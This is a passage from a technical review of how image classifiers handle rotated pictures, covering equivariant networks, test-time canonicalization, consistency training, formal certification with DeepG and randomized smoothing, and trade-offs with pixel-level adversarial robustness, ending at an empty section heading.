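where T⁻ʳ undoes r quarter turns and s − r counts round in fours. In words, the network turns each slice of the filter and also moves the slices along by one map for every quarter turn. It needs both steps. Suppose a filter responds to a vertical edge just left of a horizontal one. After a quarter turn, the edges have exchanged directions as well as places, so a filter that looked for a vertical edge in the new place would miss the pattern.

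To classify the picture, the network takes the average or maximum over all positions and all four maps. A quarter turn only reorders the values, which changes neither the average nor the maximum, so the class scores are exactly the same for all four turns, whatever values the filters have. Pooling over the group thus converts equivariance into invariance. Networks usually leave this step until the end, because doing it earlier would discard the directions of edges, which later layers can use to tell shapes apart.

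### What happens between the quarter turns

The argument does not cover a picture tilted by 20°. Two of the four filter copies respond equally to a gradual edge at 45°, each at 71% of full strength by the same cosine rule. The pooled value therefore changes whether the network takes the largest response, which is 29% lower than for an upright edge, or the sum, which is 41% higher. Using eight filter angles instead of four would limit the fall in the largest response to about 8%, but a filter turned by 45° no longer fits the pixel grid, so the symmetry becomes approximate.

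A network can be perfectly invariant to quarter turns and still change its prediction at 10°. It will then make the same change at 100°, 190° and 280°, because each of those turns is a 10° tilt followed by exact quarter turns, and its accuracy curve will repeat every 90°.

The same repetition reduces the amount of augmentation needed. A network that is exactly invariant to quarter turns needs training only on rotations of up to 45° in either direction, since every other angle differs from one of these by a whole number of quarter turns. Built-in symmetry and augmentation therefore complement each other, though researchers often present them as competing approaches.

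### A recent equivariant network

Zhao and colleagues applied this principle to Mamba, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It keeps a running memory h, which it updates at each patch x by the rule

h_i = A_i h_(i−1) + B_i x_i

where A and B depend on the patch. The result depends on the order of the patches, so turning the picture changes it. VMamba, a standard version for images, reads the patches along four paths, but a turned picture still produces different sequences. The researchers' version, EQ-VMamba, uses four paths that are quarter turns of one another, each with its own set of features. Turning the picture then only exchanges the paths. They made every other part of the network equivariant too, and an experiment showed that this was worthwhile. Replacing the paths alone brought no consistent improvement.

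The comparison used ImageNet-100 and four ranges of rotation during training.

| Rotation in training | VMamba upright | VMamba at 90° | VMamba at 180° | VMamba at 270° | EQ-VMamba at all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Within ±30° | 87.8% | 77.8% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 88.6% |
| Within ±120° | 86.5% | 84.2% | 79.1% | 83.3% | 88.4% |
| Full circle | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 88.5% |

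EQ-VMamba scores between 88.4% and 88.6% depending on the training, against 85.0% to 86.5% for VMamba with the strongest augmentation. The gap is probably larger in the worst case. EQ-VMamba classifies the same pictures correctly at all four rotations, so its worst-case accuracy is also about 88.5%. VMamba's worst-case accuracy can't exceed 85.0%, and it would be lower if the network misclassifies different pictures at different rotations.

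The equivariant network also has only 10 million parameters, a third as many as VMamba, because its four orientations share them. However, it takes about 1.2 times as long per picture and needs training from scratch. It is exactly equivariant only when the picture divides evenly into patches, since otherwise the patches will fall differently after a turn.

A simpler way to get exact invariance to quarter turns is to run an ordinary network on all four turns and average the results. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a VMamba narrow enough that its four runs together took about as much compute as one run of EQ-VMamba. It reached 84.5% on upright pictures, four points below EQ-VMamba. An engineer who already has a good network and enough compute to run it four times at full size might still prefer averaging, since the comparison tested averaging only with the narrow network.

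ImageNet-100 has about 130,000 training pictures, which is very few by current standards. Built-in symmetry may help less when networks are trained on billions of pictures that include more tilted objects, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

### Turning the picture upright first

Canonicalization leaves the classifier alone and corrects the picture. A program tries several rotations of the incoming picture, gives each an *energy*, which should be low when the picture looks ordinary, and passes the one with the lowest energy to the classifier:

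θ* = the angle θ that minimises E(R_θ x), and the prediction is f(R_θ* x)

If the program tries every angle, the result can't depend on the picture's initial orientation. A picture and its rotated copy have the same set of rotated versions, so the same version has the lowest energy in both cases. This ignores damage from cropping and interpolation, and assumes that no two versions tie. Neither the energy function nor the classifier needs any rotational symmetry.

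Invariance doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. An energy that always selected upside-down images would make the classifier consistent but often wrong. The method's usefulness therefore depends on the choice of energy.

Some methods avoid the search by estimating the angle directly. Artificial mental rotation, from 2025, adds a small module to a trained classifier, which stays fixed. The module is trained on upright pictures rotated by known random angles, and learns to recover the angle from the classifier's internal features. In use, the module estimates the angle, a program turns the picture back, and the classifier has to run a second time. The module can't help with 3D rotations, and it might also learn to read the angle from the compression traces that Woehrer found.

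#### Borrowing an energy from a larger model

Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, take the energy from models that have already seen enormous numbers of photographs. Their method, FoCAL, needs no further training of the classifier. Part of the energy comes from CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches the name of each category:

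E = average score − ½ × highest score

CLIP's energy is low when one category matches strongly and the rest match poorly. A second energy comes from Stable Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise. FoCAL adds noise to the picture and measures how badly Stable Diffusion predicts it, since the error should be smaller for familiar-looking pictures. In a test, FoCAL found the correct orientation 69% of the time with CLIP's energy, 83% with Stable Diffusion's and 90% with both. For rotated ImageNet pictures, it used only CLIP's energy to save computation.

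They tried eight angles, 45° apart, on pictures turned by random multiples of 45°. The last column shows accuracy when the program is given the true angle, so the only remaining loss comes from damage to the picture.

| Classifier | Upright, without FoCAL | Upright, with FoCAL | Rotated, without FoCAL | Rotated, with FoCAL | Rotated, true angle known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
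| ViT | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

FoCAL greatly improves accuracy on rotated pictures, but it also loses a lot on upright ones because it sometimes turns a picture that needed no correction. For the ResNet-50, it gains 13.4 points on rotated pictures and loses 8.9 on upright ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if at least 40% of pictures arrive at random angles. The threshold is 35% for the ViT and 22% for CLIP. The share of rotated pictures easily exceeds these thresholds for a microscope, but not for a car's camera.

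The experiment is also easier than ordinary use, because one of the eight angles always undoes the rotation exactly. In ordinary use, even the best of the eight angles can leave a tilt of up to 22.5°. A picture tilted by 20°, for example, would stay tilted by 20° at best. A finer search, or a classifier that tolerates moderate tilts, would handle the remaining tilt.

Testing eight angles with CLIP's energy takes about eight times as much computation as classifying the picture once. Adding five steps of Stable Diffusion for each angle raises this to about 56 times. The evaluations can run in parallel on suitable hardware, which reduces the delay but not the total computation.

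Straightening images with FoCAL worked better than averaging over the same rotations. With CLIP as the classifier, accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 images was 65.4% with no correction, 82.8% with averaging and 93.7% with FoCAL. Averaging gives weight to many poor views because most of the rotated copies are tilted or upside down.

#### Using an out-of-distribution score, with a gate

Lindner and colleagues noticed that researchers had already developed many scores for how unfamiliar a picture looks to a classifier, and that any such out-of-distribution (OOD) score can serve as the energy. They compared about twenty scores and nine search methods on pictures that had been slanted and resized as well as rotated. Scores based on distance did best. A typical one measures how far the classifier's internal features for a rotated version of the picture are from those of the most similar training pictures.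 Scores based only on the classifier's final outputs did worse, which fits the earlier evidence that a classifier can be confident at the wrong angle.

The score used to choose the angle makes a large difference on SI-Score's rotation set, in which only the pasted object rotates. Choosing among 17 angles by an energy based on the final outputs raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 48.3%, while choosing by distance to the nearest training images of the predicted class raised it to 60.7%. Averaging the predictions over 16 rotations reached 54.9%.

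To protect upright pictures, Lindner and colleagues added two gates. With S for the OOD score and τ for a threshold that the engineer sets, the program replaces the original picture only if

S(x) > τ and S(R_θ* x) < S(x)

The selection gate starts a search only if S(x) > τ, which leaves familiar-looking pictures unchanged and saves computation. The acceptance gate keeps the original unless the search finds something more familiar. Raising τ protects more upright pictures but leaves more rotated ones uncorrected. On handwritten characters, some settings kept most of the accuracy on upright pictures and much of the gain on altered ones. The trade-off was worse on a set of sketches, but it improved when the researchers accepted a correction only if it lowered S(x) by a clear margin.

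These results come from test sets in which either every picture was altered or none was, and the researchers had no realistic mixture to test. They also chose τ using pictures altered in the same way as the test pictures, so an engineer still needs some idea of which alterations to expect.

When retraining is possible, it often works better than correcting images at test time. On altered MNIST digits, Lindner and colleagues' method was 89.8% accurate without a gate, compared with 98.7% for a classifier trained on such alterations. On EMNIST, which adds letters to the digits, the gap was much wider, at 56.1% against 82.1%. A hybrid used the OOD score only to choose between the ordinary classifier and the one trained with augmentation for each picture. On EMNIST, it beat straightening with an energy trained for the purpose, and it requires no search.

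### Teaching a trained network to be consistent

Consistency training starts from a network that already works and adds a penalty whenever it treats a picture and its altered copy differently. In its general form, the loss is

total loss = classification loss + λ × mismatch between x and R_θ x

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The mismatch may compare predictions or something deeper in the network. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, compare the parts of the picture that the prediction depends on. Their concern is that a network might name a dog correctly both times, once from its head and once from the grass around it.

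Their method has two stages. In the first, a program takes each picture that the network classifies correctly and confidently and divides it into regions. It selects regions one at a time, always choosing the one that most strengthens the prediction, until the selected regions are enough on their own to support it. This gives an ordered list, such as a dog's head, then its chest, without anyone marking the important regions by hand. In the second stage, the program rotates or mirrors the picture and trains the network to rank the corresponding regions highest, in the same order.

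On ImageNet-100, this raised ViT-B/16's score for how well the selected regions matched before and after alteration from 0.14 to 0.27, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by 0.28 points. On the full ImageNet, average accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, neither of which is a transformer, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by up to 0.30 points.

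Jiao and colleagues report averages, which aren't comparable with the 16-point gain in worst-case accuracy from worst-of-10 training. Still, a half-point gain would be of little use to an engineer who wants a classifier to handle tilted images. The method is more promising for someone who needs to know that a prediction is based on the object itself.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Training | Must the engineer know the alterations beforehand? | Extra work per picture | Main weakness |
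|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | Full training or fine-tuning | Yes, including the range of angles | None | Can cost upright accuracy, and depends on how software fills the corners |
| Worst-of-10 training | About six times as long | Yes | None | Ten tries can miss the worst angle |
| Voting | None | Yes | One run for each copy | Can hurt networks that handle small tilts badly |
| Equivariant network | From scratch | Yes, and they must form a group | About 1.2 times as long for EQ-VMamba | Exact only at the built-in angles |
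| Canonicalization | None, or a small module | Yes, but the engineer can change them later | From two runs to dozens | Turns some upright pictures wrongly |
| Consistency training | Fine-tuning | Yes | None | Small gains in accuracy so far |

Every remedy requires someone to decide in advance which alterations matter. Canonicalization is the most flexible, because handling a new kind of alteration means changing the search and perhaps the energy, but not the classifier. That makes it attractive when the classifier is too expensive to retrain or belongs to another company. For a camera that might slip by 20°, worst-of-10 training looks like the better choice, since it has the strongest evidence in that range and adds no computation to each prediction.

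### When the orientation carries the meaning

More invariance can make a classifier less useful. A classifier that is invariant to quarter turns gives the same answer for all four orientations of a picture, so it can't tell a left arrow from a right arrow, however long it trains. It would also be a poor choice for detecting people who have fallen. Straightening the picture of a person on the floor would remove the evidence of the fall.

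Equivariance is less drastic because it keeps the orientation in the output, but it still prevents a network from using position in the frame as a clue. In an upright street photograph, a smooth grey area near the top is probably sky and one near the bottom is probably road. An equivariant network can't tell them apart this way, so it has to work out which way is up from the cars, buildings and people in the scene.

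In their segmentation tests, Zhao and colleagues measured how much the typical layout of region labels changes when images are rotated. It changed to varying degrees in four collections of ordinary photographs, and hardly at all in aerial and medical collections. Segmentation scores are the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Collection | VMamba-S, upright | EQ-VMamba-S, upright |
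|---|---|---|
| ADE20K (everyday scenes) | 41.7 | 39.9 |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| LoveDA (aerial) | 40.9 | 44.0 |
| Potsdam (aerial) | 56.1 | 62.0 |
| MoNuSAC (cells) | 56.1 | 61.1 |

Built-in symmetry helped most on pictures with no natural top. On the everyday scenes of ADE20K, the equivariant network scored 1.8 points lower, though its smaller number of parameters may have contributed. It did slightly better on Cityscapes, even though street scenes have a very definite top, perhaps because other clues in the scene made up for the loss of a fixed upright direction. On ADE20K pictures rotated by quarter turns, VMamba-S fell to 19.6 while the equivariant EQ-VMamba-S stayed at 39.9, so the 1.8-point loss could be worth accepting if such turns are common.

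A system can often identify an object and still record its orientation. Canonicalization produces an angle as well as a straightened picture, so a program can report that an image shows a person and that the person is lying sideways. Engineers can also limit the rotation tolerance to the tilts they expect, which keeps a 6 distinct from a 9.

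## Can a classifier be proved stable over a range of angles?

Testing a classifier at 1° and 2° doesn't prove that it is stable at 1.5°, and any finite list of angles leaves such gaps. Pei and colleagues listed every distinct rotated image, but that doesn't work with bilinear interpolation, so a proof has to cover a whole range of angles at once.

### Closing in on the flip angle from both sides

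A certified range is a range of angles over which a prediction provably doesn't change. Suppose a program certifies a picture from −8° to 8°, and a search finds that the prediction changes at −13°. Then

8° < φ(x) ≤ 13°

Proving that a classifier is stable up to some angle gives a lower limit on the flip angle, and finding an angle at which it fails gives an upper limit. An unsuccessful proof attempt or search doesn't establish the corresponding limit.

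Worst-case accuracy has similar limits. It is at least the share of pictures that a program certifies as correctly classified throughout the range, and at most the share for which a search finds no error. These limits can be close. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) used 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, of which the network classified 74 correctly when upright. It certified 65 of the 74 for rotations within 10° and found failures for 8 by trying 100 random rotations of each. One picture remained undecided, so worst-case accuracy on this sample was either 65% or 66%.

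### One pixel from 0° to 5°

The researchers' method, DeepG, starts by limiting the value of each pixel. As an invented example, take a pixel 23 steps to the right of the centre, with brightness 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A thin horizontal line of brightness 0.8 runs one row below it, and everything else nearby has brightness 0.2. As the picture turns counter-clockwise, the line sweeps up across the pixel. After a turn by θ, the software reads the pixel's value from a point 23 sin θ rows lower in the original, and bilinear interpolation gives

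v(θ) = 0.2 + 0.6 × max(0, 1 − |23 sin θ − 1|)

The value rises from 0.2 to a peak of 0.8 near 2.5° and is back at 0.2 by 5°.

DeepG encloses this curve between two straight lines. To find the upper line, it samples some angles and picks the line that is closest to the samples on average without passing below any of them. At whole degrees from 0° to 5°, the values are 0.20, 0.44, 0.68, 0.68, 0.44 and 0.20, and the best line is almost flat at about 0.68. That line isn't a valid upper bound, because the curve reaches 0.80 between two samples.

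The correction uses a limit on how fast the curve can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. The curve's value changes by at most 0.241 per degree, and because the line slopes slightly, the difference between curve and line changes by at most 0.245 per degree. The next step is to divide the range into five 1° pieces and measure the difference at the middle of each. No angle is more than 0.5° from the middle of its piece, so the curve can exceed the line by at most the excess measured there plus 0.12 (0.5 × 0.245). The largest measured excess, at 2.5°, is also 0.12, so raising the line by 0.24 makes it valid at every angle in the range.

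This raises the line twice as far as necessary. With 50 pieces of 0.1°, the same calculation gives 0.122, barely more than the true shortfall of 0.120. DeepG saves computation by subdividing only the pieces where the possible excess is still too large.

The lower line, at about 0.2, needs hardly any correction. Both lines are now valid, but they let the pixel take any value from 0.2 to 0.8 at almost any angle. Splitting the range at 2.5° helps much more than correcting the lines precisely. The curve is nearly straight in each half, so two lines less than 0.005 apart can enclose it, before any safety margin is added. The program then certifies each half separately, and the two proofs together cover the whole range.

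### From pixels to a prediction

DeepG passes the lines for all the pixels to a verifier, a program that calculates limits on the network's scores for every picture that fits between the lines. Because the lines depend on the angle, they preserve information about which pixels change together. Suppose a neuron subtracts one pixel from another, and both rise from 0.2 to 0.8 as the picture turns. Fixed limits of 0.2 and 0.8 would allow a difference anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6. Lines that rise with the angle show that the difference stays close to zero.

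The verifier works through the network layer by layer. A weighted sum of straight lines is another straight line, so sums cause no difficulty. Replacing negative values with zero puts a bend in the line, and the verifier has to enclose the bend between new straight lines, which adds some slack. At the end, it checks whether

lowest possible score of class c − highest possible score of class i > 0

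for the correct class c and every other class i. If so, no angle in the range can change the prediction.

The limits also allow pictures that no rotation can produce, such as one whose left half matches a turn of 1° and whose right half matches a turn of 4°. The proof has to cover these pictures too, so it can fail even when the classifier handles every real rotation correctly.

### From DeepG to Super-DeepG

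The first DeepG experiments included rotations of MNIST digits within 30°. The network classified 98 of 100 upright digits correctly. An earlier method with fixed limits for each pixel certified 7 of those 98, and DeepG certified 86. Random rotations produced no failures, so the other 12 were undecided.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tightened the limits by using several connected line segments instead of one straight line. A more exact verifier alone raised the number of certified digits to 89, and adding the connected segments raised it to 91, at 28 seconds per digit.

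In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) made DeepG much faster. Their version, Super-DeepG, relies on a proof that the best line for the samples must touch at least one of them, so it can calculate the candidate lines directly instead of running a separate optimisation for each pixel. It also replaces DeepG's repeated subdivision with a fixed grid of equal pieces, so a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once.

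The table gives results for 100 pictures from each dataset. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and range | Size of each separately certified piece | Correct upright | Certified | DeepG, time per picture | Super-DeepG, time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 6° | 98 | 86 | 48 s | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, ±30° | 1° | 98 | 98 | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 1° | 74 | 65 | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |
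| TinyImageNet, ±5° | 0.02° | 59 | 18 | not run | 3.7 s |

Where both methods ran, they certified the same number of pictures. DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, so the difference in hardware explains part of the speed-up, which reached 526 times.

When the pieces were 1° wide instead of 6°, both methods certified every digit that the network had classified correctly. The 12 digits left without a proof at 6° were therefore stable too, and all 98 digits have flip angles above 30°.

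The TinyImageNet result leaves far more uncertainty. That network had no special training for rotation, and its worst-case accuracy on the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 59%. A search for failures would lower the upper limit.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, also apply DeepG's limits to objects that move separately. They calculate limits for each part of a scene, such as the two arms of a simulated robot, then combine them to work out which actions a controller could take and which states the system could reach.

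### Tilting the camera, and why unproved does not mean unsafe

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Batten and colleagues to camera movements. A homography is the rule that maps one view of a flat surface onto another. Roll, which turns the camera about its line of sight, is exactly an in-plane rotation of the picture. Pitch tilts the camera up or down and yaw turns it left or right, so both change the perspective.

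The researchers tested small benchmark networks on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table shows the share of cases they certified for rotations from 0° to 5°.

| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Some traffic signs may have no failure within 5° of roll, even though the verifier proved 0% of them stable. The verifier ran out of time in 178 traffic-sign cases, about 30% of what should be 600 cases across six kinds of movement (three turns and three shifts). In the other cases, it finished without a proof because it found a picture within the limits that the network would classify differently. That picture may not be one that any camera movement could produce.

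An earlier result from Batten and colleagues shows that this happens. They tested a two-layer network on 50 MNIST digits with rotations of up to 5°. With straight lines, the verifier certified 26% of the digits and reported a counterexample for the other 74%. With connected segments, it certified 28% and reported a counterexample for 72%. At least one digit therefore had a reported counterexample with straight lines and a proof of stability with connected segments. If the proof is valid, that counterexample wasn't a real rotation.

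To show that a classifier really fails, a tester has to rotate the original picture by a specific angle and run the classifier on the result. This could quickly settle many of the traffic-sign cases. Many of them are probably real failures, since these networks are already known to be fragile under small changes to individual pixels, as Durand and colleagues note.

The certificates cover rotations in only one direction, from 0° to 5°, so a certified prediction could still change at −2°. They therefore don't set a lower limit on the flip angle.

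Wider ranges are harder to certify. For yaw on MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% for a 1° range to 25% for 5° and 0% for 10°. Some of the decline may reflect real failures by the classifier, but the limits also become looser over a wider range unless the program splits it into smaller ones.

The researchers also trained a classifier to detect whether a runway is visible. Although its training included random rotations of up to 10°, they certified only 1% of its test pictures under rotations of 1°. They treat this as evidence of limited robustness, but the certified share alone doesn't show how many of the other 99% the classifier actually fails on.

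### Training a network that is easier to certify

Balunović and colleagues found that training affects how many proofs succeed. They compared several training methods on MNIST digits shifted by up to 2 pixels in each direction. One method was adversarial training, which trains the network on images with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. The shares in the last two columns are out of the digits that the network classified correctly without a shift.

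| Training | Accuracy, unshifted | Random shifts found a failure | DeepG certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Random shifts | 99.0% | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial pixel changes | 98.9% | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Both | 99.1% | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Training on random shifts removed most of the failures that random tests could find, but fewer than half of the digits were proved stable. Adding adversarial pixel changes to the training raised that share by about 30 percentage points, while removing only a few more of the known failures. This is probably because the limits on each pixel also allow slightly noisy images. A network that tolerates noise is easier to certify, even if it behaves nearly the same on real shifts.

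Certified training makes the calculated limits part of the training objective, so that the network learns to give the right answer for everything the limits allow. This can reduce accuracy a lot. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way classified 40.2% of the pictures correctly, and Balunović and colleagues certified 82.2% of those for rotations within 2°. A smaller ResNet with adversarial training classified 83.8% correctly, and they certified 91.1% of those. Multiplying the two percentages for each network gives a rough certified share of all pictures, 33% for the first and 76% for the second.

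Certified training allows much faster verification. Cohen and colleagues compared Super-DeepG with a fast verifier called FGV, which uses simpler limits for each pixel. On an MNIST network trained for FGV, both certified about 94% of digits within 30°, and FGV took 0.002 seconds per digit. On a CIFAR-10 network without that training, FGV certified at most 23% of pictures within 10°, however finely it split the range, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

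### Voting over random angles

The verifiers described so far are too slow or imprecise for large ImageNet networks. Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. It certifies a smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over rotated copies of the image, much as Engstrom and colleagues did, but draws the angles from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the image is tilted by another 5°, the bell curve shifts by 5°. Most of the angles it covers stay the same, so the vote can change only gradually.

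Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Let p_A be a lower limit on the leading class's share of the vote and p_B an upper limit on the share of any other class. If rotations combine perfectly, the winner stays the same for every extra turn up to

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, with σ = 20°, p_A = 95% and p_B = 5%, the certified radius is 10 × (1.645 + 1.645), or about 33°.

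Each digital rotation adds blur, so rotating an image twice doesn't give the same result as rotating it once by the total angle. Fischer and colleagues deal with this by limiting the size of the difference and adding a second, inner vote over copies with random pixel noise. If the inner vote can withstand any pixel change of that size, the extra blur can't affect the result.

The meaning of the certificate depends on how the method handles the interpolation error. Ignoring the error gives a useful defence but no guarantee. Estimating it from sample pictures gives a guarantee that holds for a new picture with a known probability. The strongest version starts from the picture the system receives, which may already be tilted, and calculates limits on every original that could have produced it. This is the hardest to compute but the closest to what a system needs in use, when nobody has the upright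 original. DeepG, by contrast, certifies rotations of a known starting picture.

Fischer and colleagues certified rotations within 30° for half of their inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% over the same range on full ImageNet. Its method certifies a dense set of angles against changes in pixel values, then uses a Lipschitz argument to show that the image at any angle in between is close enough to a certified one.

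These certificates are probabilistic because the program estimates the vote from a finite sample. A confidence level of 99.9% means that the procedure produces a false certificate at most 0.1% of the time, not that 99.9% of the angles are safe. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an engineer who deploys the original network without the vote has no certificate.

Another approach to large networks is to search for the worst transformation. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) describes one such search, GeoRobust, and applies it to ImageNet ResNets and vision transformers. Given unlimited time, the search converges on the worst case if the network's outputs change at a limited rate. A run that stops without finding a failure proves stability only if the tester also knows a limit on that rate.

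### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies only to the exact image processing that the proof describes. If the proof assumes bilinear interpolation and black corners, it doesn't cover other interpolation methods or mirrored corners. Durand and colleagues certified 34% of CIFAR-10 pictures with black corners and 42% with mirrored corners, for yaw from 0° to 2.5°.

When a camera only rotates about its own centre, the geometry in the homography study is exact even if the scene isn't flat. When the camera also moves sideways or forwards, the proof applies only to a flat scene with nothing blocking the view. In both cases, a real camera records new scenery at the edges of the frame, while the proof covers images whose edges are filled in artificially. The certified range doesn't cover lens distortion, motion blur or changing light unless the proof includes them separately.

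Proofs also depend on correct software. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected their code for the pixel limits, which had left out a term in the Lipschitz constant. If the constant is too small, the safety margin can be too small, and the program may certify a picture that it shouldn't. Rounding is another risk, because proofs usually assume exact numbers and computers store approximate ones. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes an experiment that exploits these rounding errors and proposes a smoothing procedure that accounts for them.

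A stable prediction can be wrong. Li and colleagues define their goal as keeping the prediction the same under every allowed rotation, which doesn't require the prediction to be correct. Cohen and colleagues count a picture as certified only if the network labels it correctly throughout the range.

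## Does tolerance of rotation predict robustness to other changes?

A classifier that tolerates rotation does not reliably tolerate small changes to an image's pixels, and training for one kind of tolerance can weaken the other. It is less clear whether tolerance of rotation helps with natural changes, such as photographs from a new source, because the main study of natural shifts did not measure flip angles.

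### Small changes to individual pixels

A pixel attack makes every pixel slightly brighter or darker to cause an error, changing none by more than a limit ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white, which a person hardly notices. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that raise the classifier's loss and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on the attacked pictures.

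If robustness were a single property, adversarial training would also improve tolerance of rotation. Engstrom and colleagues included adversarially trained networks in their tests of rotations within 30° and small shifts:

| Dataset and training | Upright | Worst rotation | Worst shift | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 71.0% | 89.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.7% | 72.0% | 34.1% | 1.2% |
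| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 24.7% | 66.2% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.2% | 21.0% | 59.0% | 6.0% |

Adversarial training made almost no difference to tolerance of rotation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored slightly lower than the standard one, but it also classified fewer upright pictures correctly. Of the pictures each network classified correctly when upright, the adversarially trained network classified 26% correctly at every angle, and the standard network 27%.

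On MNIST, adversarial training cut worst-case accuracy under shifts from 89.8% to 34.1% but did not change tolerance of rotation. Testing rotation alone would not have shown this drop, so rotation and shifts need separate tests even though they are similar geometric changes.

### Does one kind of tolerance cost the other?

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues proved in *Can we have it all?* (2021) that tolerance of rotation can conflict with tolerance of pixel attacks. They used an artificial task with two equally common classes. The centre pixel indicates the right class with probability p, and every other pixel carries a tiny hint that is useful only when combined with the rest. A pixel attack can reverse all the hints but not the centre pixel. A rotation rearranges the hints and leaves the centre in place.

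Let A be a classifier's accuracy under the pixel attack and S its accuracy under random rotation. The two halves of their theorem amount to one inequality:

A + S × (1 − p) / p ≤ 1

If p is 60%, a classifier that is 95% accurate under rotation can be at most 37% accurate under attack. If p is 90%, the limit rises to 89%, and a classifier that uses only the centre pixel is 90% accurate under both rotation and attack. The conflict is therefore severe only when the features that resist pixel attacks are weak. The theorem doesn't establish how weak they are in real photographs.

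Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied a similar task in which a rotation or shift can move the reliable pixel and hide it among the others. A classifier that resists such moves has to ignore that pixel. As the number of possible hiding places grows, the lowest possible error, averaged over the two attacks, approaches 50%, which a classifier can reach by always giving the same answer. The effect was much smaller on real images, where a single network trained against both attacks usually had an error rate 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against each attack separately.

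Kamath and colleagues measured the rate of invariance, the share of test images whose prediction stays the same after a random rotation. This measure tries only a random angle and doesn't search for the flip angle. Training on wider rotations made predictions more stable under rotation and less stable under pixel attacks, both for ordinary networks and for networks with built-in quarter-turn symmetry. Adversarial training with larger pixel changes had the reverse effect.

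The table gives the accuracy of one network type, VGG16, on CIFAR-10. Rotations cover the full circle, and the pixel attack uses ε = 8/255.

| Training | Upright | Random rotation | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Both, at full strength throughout | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations first, then both with growing strength | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

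Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points, but it lowered accuracy on upright pictures by 25. Of the pictures that the network got right when upright, the share that withstood the attack rose from 56% to 60%. These figures are mostly evidence that the network became worse at the whole task. The rate of invariance is better evidence of a real trade-off, because it doesn't count an initial misclassification as a failure. Kamath and colleagues also found that pictures lay closer to a decision boundary, on average, after training on wider rotations.

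Part of the trade-off comes from the difficulty of learning to tolerate rotations and resist pixel attacks at the same time, since gradually increasing the strength during training improved all three accuracies. A network first trained to resist pixel attacks lost that ability completely when it was then trained on rotations alone.

*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) tested each network only on pictures it had classified correctly, to reduce the effect of overall accuracy. On three datasets, stronger adversarial training for pixel robustness still tended to reduce tolerance of rotations and related whole-picture changes. But it increased tolerance of flow attacks, which warp a picture locally by moving neighbouring pixels by slightly different amounts.

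*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows that tolerance of shifts can also reduce the adversarial robustness of linear classifiers, which base their prediction on a weighted sum of the pixels. If the sum has to stay the same however the picture shifts and wraps around, every pixel needs the same weight, so the classifier can use only the average brightness.

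Suppose one class is a white dot on a grey 28 × 28 picture and the other is a black dot on the same grey. Their average brightness differs by 1/784 of the brightness range, so changing every pixel by about 0.0006 is enough to change the prediction of a classifier that relies on the average. A classifier that uses only the dot's usual position would withstand changes of almost 0.5, but it would fail if the dot moved.

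### Does built-in symmetry help against pixel attacks?

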